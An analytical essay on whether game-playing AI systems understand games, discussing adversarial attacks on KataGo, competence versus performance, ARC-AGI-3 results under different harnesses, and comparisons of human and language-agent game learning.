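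A new opponent at Go plays on the same board under the same rules, whereas a new game has different rules. A chess grandmaster's bad play at Go is no evidence about her understanding of chess. But if a weak player could beat her at chess nine times out of ten with a trick that other amateurs saw through, people would wonder what she had understood. The strongest Go programs turned out to be vulnerable to this kind of trick.

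### How a weak player beat KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, they capture the group and remove it from the board. Players call a group alive if the opponent can't capture it, for example because it encloses two separate empty points that the opponent can't fill at the same time.

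In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second program, the adversary, to play against frozen copies of it. When a Go program trained by self-play looks ahead, it predicts its opponent's replies with its own network. The adversary used KataGo's network instead. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it, and it played early, weak versions of KataGo before the strong ones.

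The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, but it did so by exploiting the scoring rules. It took one corner and left some stones scattered in KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under the computer rules KataGo was using, the territory around the scattered stones didn't count for KataGo. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them, so these defeats are weak evidence about how well KataGo understands Go.

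Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing too early and trained another adversary, which found a more serious weakness. The adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captured the ring. KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games with 4,096 visits per move (roughly the number of positions its search examines), a setting at which it is much stronger than any human. With ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before it lost the ring.

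The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, and its method is simple enough to teach, according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023). One of the researchers, the amateur player Kellin Pelrine, learned it from records of the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other leading programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt, lost to people using the same method. KataGo's creator told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

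### Teaching KataGo about rings

KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained such rings. The original adversary soon won almost no games. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved network, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the latest KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which mostly combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained a new attack on each program.

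| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| More of this practice, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attacks in the table captured rings. KataGo's December 2023 network also lost 91% of games at 512 visits to an unrelated attack, in which it gave away two stones for no benefit. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

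Extra training did protect the programs from attacks they had practised against. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all eight earlier adversaries. The ninth adversary used a smaller group inside the ring, a difference that hardly matters to a human defender.

### A wrong concept or a gap in a sound one

These defeats may show that KataGo has no concept of a living group, only something that matches the concept in nearly every game. Or KataGo may have a sound concept that doesn't cover large rings.

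In the comments on a forum post, *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's creator proposed a mechanism that would support the first reading. The network could count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. If a stone receives a total of three from the east and has one liberty of its own, it passes a total of four to the west. This works on any group that doesn't form a loop. On a ring, the total returns to stones that have already added their liberties, and they add them again. A ring with three liberties might seem to have six after two laps and nine after three, so the network would treat it as safe even though the opponent needed only three moves to capture it.

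He was more than 70% confident that this was roughly right. When he edited positions to break the ring without letting the inner group escape, KataGo's misjudgement disappeared. Wang and colleagues also compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. The network's activity was fairly similar up to its 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few channels of the 26th. The transformer's defeats count against the hypothesis, since its network doesn't have to pass totals between neighbours, but they don't affect another part of his explanation. He estimated that vulnerable large rings occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training does little to make a network learn a more complicated count that handles them.

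The second reading relies on linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence and performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can pass an exam without competence by cheating, or fail it despite being competent because of nerves. Researchers who study language models often discount a model's success because it may lack competence, but seldom consider that a model that fails may still be competent. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that this is due to anthropocentric bias, the unjustified use of human standards.

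They describe three factors that can hide a competence:

1. The test may demand something extra. A language model may give the grammatical one of two sentences a higher probability, yet do worse when asked to name the better sentence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example of a model that can't answer a test about false beliefs in the required format, although its probabilities favour the right answer.
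2. The system may have too little computation. Some models fail a problem when they must answer at once and solve it when they can reason first.
3. Another mechanism may interfere. A network that has learned a general method for addition can still give wrong answers because of sums it memorised earlier.

None of these excuses fits KataGo well. Against the adversary, it only has to make a legal move, as in any game of Go. More computation helps, but even ten million visits usually weren't enough. Interference is the most plausible excuse, since Leela's chess network often computed a winning move in an earlier layer and then discarded it. But the activity in KataGo's 26th layer shows only where a ring makes a difference to the network. It is no evidence that an earlier layer had counted the ring's liberties correctly.

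How KataGo learned about rings is more informative. A player who had a sound concept of a living group but hadn't met large rings should need only a few examples to cope with rings of every size. Human novices can learn the defence from a simple explanation. KataGo practised on many examples and still lost when the rings were slightly different. This slow, patchy learning fits the first reading better. But the defeats can't establish Tseng and colleagues' conclusion that Go programs "fail to represent" ring shapes, and the trained networks were harder to exploit than the original.

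Reaching that conclusion just because KataGo counts in an odd way would be a mistake that Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a method must be inferior if people don't use it. Passing totals between stones would be a good way to count liberties if it gave the right answer for rings.

People may also overestimate human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human competence. No human champion has had to face an opponent who trained for thousands of games against a frozen copy of her. One commenter on the forum post imagined doing this to a simulation of Magnus Carlsen, and such training might well find a way to beat him. But amateurs probably could not easily see through the trick, and the real Carlsen could change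 his play after losing to it.

KataGo therefore seems to understand living groups in most positions but not around large rings. In ordinary positions, its judgement depends on what decides whether a group lives. Around a ring, it also depends on whether the stones link back to one another, even when this doesn't affect the group's safety. Anyone who requires a concept to hold throughout Go will deny that KataGo has the concept of a living group, but those who accept piecemeal understanding in people, as Freeborn does, can accept it here too.

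### Using a map and making one

A player could understand one game completely and still be unable to learn another. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Yiling Wu (2026) makes this point with two systems that have the same map, a table showing which of six locations have a passage between them. Both systems search the map in the same way, so both can find the shortest route between any two locations, including routes the map's maker never considered.

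Now both systems receive reports about a different set of passages between the same six places. The reports state whether each of the 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 possible passages exists. One system enters the reports in a new table. The other keeps its old table and still answers questions about the old passages perfectly. An examiner could have asked every possible question about the first map without learning which system could make a second one.

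This example distinguishes using a map from making one, and Wu adds similar cases to distinguish several ways of learning. A system that sorts devices into two classes might apply any rule it is given but be unable to work out the rule from sorted examples. Another might learn well from examples but, when allowed to pick them, choose the same useless device sixteen times. A third might learn the rule and lose it when its memory is cleared. Wu therefore distinguishes five kinds of evidence.

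| What researchers have established | What they can credit the system with | What needs further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It tracks something across different presentations | Recognising that thing | Learning to recognise new things |
| It has a working rule or map | Applying it, even to untested cases | Discovering the rule or making the map |
| It repeatedly learns from complete descriptions | Learning from descriptions | Learning from examples |
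| It repeatedly learns from sufficient observations | Learning from observations | Choosing what to observe |
| It keeps and reuses what it learned across certain interruptions | Remembering under those conditions | Remembering for longer or in other conditions |

Wu applies the table to a claim by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. Ng wrote in 2023 that the Othello-GPT findings supported the conclusion that "LLMs build world models", and he linked this to a qualified kind of understanding. Wu classes the findings as evidence of the second kind. Othello-GPT has a representation of the board and uses it to predict legal moves, so if that is what Ng meant by understanding, the evidence supports him. The evidence doesn't show that the trained network could infer the rules of another game, choose moves that would reveal them, or remember them afterwards. Wu adds that Ng never claimed it could.

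The argument shows that skill in using a map doesn't guarantee the ability to make one, but the two may go together in practice. Wu accepts that researchers could have good reasons to infer one from the other, for instance if they knew how a system learns. The argument also leaves open whether understanding requires mapmaking. Most chess players learned the rules from somebody else, and they can understand the game even though they couldn't have worked out the rules by watching.

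The distinction also makes it important to specify which system learned. KataGo's training procedure can make new maps, in that it uses games to produce a new network, but the frozen network that Pelrine beat could not learn from its defeats.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a system can learn new games by playing them. A player has to find out how each game works and, because no goal is stated, what counts as winning. Under Wu's scheme, this requires more than learning from supplied observations, because the player's own moves determine what it observes.

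People can solve every game in the benchmark. When it was released in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (3 September 2026).

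A harness is the software that shows a model the game screen, passes on its moves and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still consult. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and which the foundation considers the fair basis for comparison. The 99.9% comes from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the text available to it at any moment. Both results date from the same day, so the difference between them isn't progress over time.

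The scores show that some AI systems can learn unfamiliar games from play. How strongly they support a general ability to do so depends on how much the games differed from the model's training. Developers could have trained models on similar games in the little over five months after the release, so even a game that was new to a model may have been of a familiar kind.

### The model or the model with its harness

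The Next Web (September 2026) headlined an article on these results *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The model did need help to get from 62.7% to 99.9%, but the harness couldn't have played the games without the model. Discussing an earlier ARC test, Wu credits a solution to the whole procedure that produced it, including the model and any program that searched through and checked the model's suggestions. By that standard, the 99.9% belongs to GPT-6 Astra and the Provider Adapter harness together.

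People may still want to know what the model contributed. Wu distinguishes three ways in which outside support can help a system:

- It can supply the finished map, for example by stating the rules of the game.
- It can preserve a map that the model made, as a notebook does.
- It can do part of the work of making the map, for example by comparing two screens and listing what changed.

If the Provider Adapter harness only preserved what the model had worked out, the model already had the competence, and the Standard harness kept it from showing some of it. A student who can do a long calculation only on paper still knows how to do it. If the harness did some of the reasoning, the model deserves less credit. Either kind of help could raise a score by 37 points, so the two scores can't show which happened. "Managing context" could also involve both, since deciding which old screens to keep requires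 some judgement about what matters in the game.

An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by replacing the OpenAI features with a plain notebook that only the model could write in. If the score stayed near 99.9%, preservation would be enough to explain the difference. If it fell to about 62.7%, the features were probably doing more than preservation, although the model might just be bad at taking notes.

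As with AlphaGo Zero's search, whether to count the harness depends on the question. Someone who only wants to predict how a product will play should test it with its harness.

### People and reasoning models learning the same games

In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared eight reasoning models with 32 people who had learned simple video games in a brain scanner. Nobody told the players the rules, and coloured shapes stood for keys, doors and other objects. The models received the same information as text, plus general hints about how such games work, which people could have known from other video games. Each model could read the whole history of its play, including its earlier reasoning.

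When the models solved a level, they usually took about as many steps as people did. The two reinforcement-learning agents needed far more experience. But this comparison leaves out the levels a player never solved, so it favours players who solve only the easier ones. People solved 75% of their levels. The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, solved 65%, and the smallest, Qwen3.5-9B, solved 11%.

The models had to win each level twice in a row before moving on, while people replayed a level until their minute on it ran out. Someone who has understood a level should be much quicker the second time, because she no longer has to discover the rules. People typically needed 32 steps for each later win, while the models typically needed 45 to 88, depending on the model. Some models described a shorter route in their written reasoning, such as fetching the key before going to the door, but then repeated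 their first winning route move for move, including the wasted trip to the locked door.

A cautious player who understands a game might still repeat a route that worked rather than take a shorter, untried one, especially if all that mattered was winning. But some of the smaller models also failed to react when moving characters were in different places from before, which caution can't explain. The repetition was rarer in the larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models, so it isn't a general limit of models that reason in words.

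### Writing a strategy and following it

In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap between stated and actual strategy in language agents that keep notes and revise them after each game. They tested the agents on three games, each with a tempting but often bad move. In small-board Othello, for example, beginners like to flip as many discs as possible, which can leave them without good moves later. In CircleCat, the player places walls one at a time to stop a cat from reaching the edge of the board. Beginners block the square next to the cat, though closing a gap further away is often better.

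People tended to make fewer of the tempting moves within about ten games. In CircleCat, all nine participants got better at closing off escape routes, and 10 of the 11 Othello players improved in the positions where a good move mattered most. Four kinds of language agent played many more games, but their improvements were irregular and often disappeared.

One agent's notes on CircleCat already included advice to close gaps that lay on several of the cat's shortest routes. In its 50th game, the agent noticed the cat approaching the top edge but didn't block an exit there until the cat was one step away, and the cat escaped through another. The agent then added to its notes, but in the next game it again waited until the cat was one step from the top edge, with two exits open, and could block only one.

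An Othello agent made a similar mistake. Near the end of one game, it wrote that the important thing was to choose a move that would let it keep playing. It then ran out of legal moves, had to pass twice and lost by 25 discs to 11. It had lost its previous game in much the same way.

These agents could state a sound principle, which is one of the abilities Hills requires for understanding, but the principle didn't reliably guide their moves. It may have come from the many strategy guides in a language model's training data, in which case writing it down shows little about what the agent learned from playing. Human beginners also break rules they can recite, though the people in this study changed how they played.

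The comparison has limits. Between 9 and 12 people played each game, and most still lost. The median player won none of the first ten games of Four in a Row and one of the last ten, and won no Othello games in either period. Guo and colleagues therefore measured the quality of individual moves instead of relying on wins. The stories about the agents' notes are selected examples, so they don't show how often an agent ignored its own advice.

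An agent might also fail to follow its strategy because it can't work out what a move will do. In Four in a Row, where pieces drop to the lowest free square in a column, one agent announced a winning move that didn't win, apparently because it had misjudged the position. It might still understand why four in a row matters. Guo and colleagues treat such errors as the most basic kind, since an agent that can't foresee the next position can't compare moves or apply a strategy properly.

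An experimenter could remove the need for foresight by showing the agent the exact position each possible move would produce. If the CircleCat agent then closed the distant gap in time, that would show that it had understood its own advice but couldn't foresee where the walls and the cat would be. If it still blocked the square next to the cat, the advice in its notes would be no better evidence of understanding than a strategy guide it had copied out.
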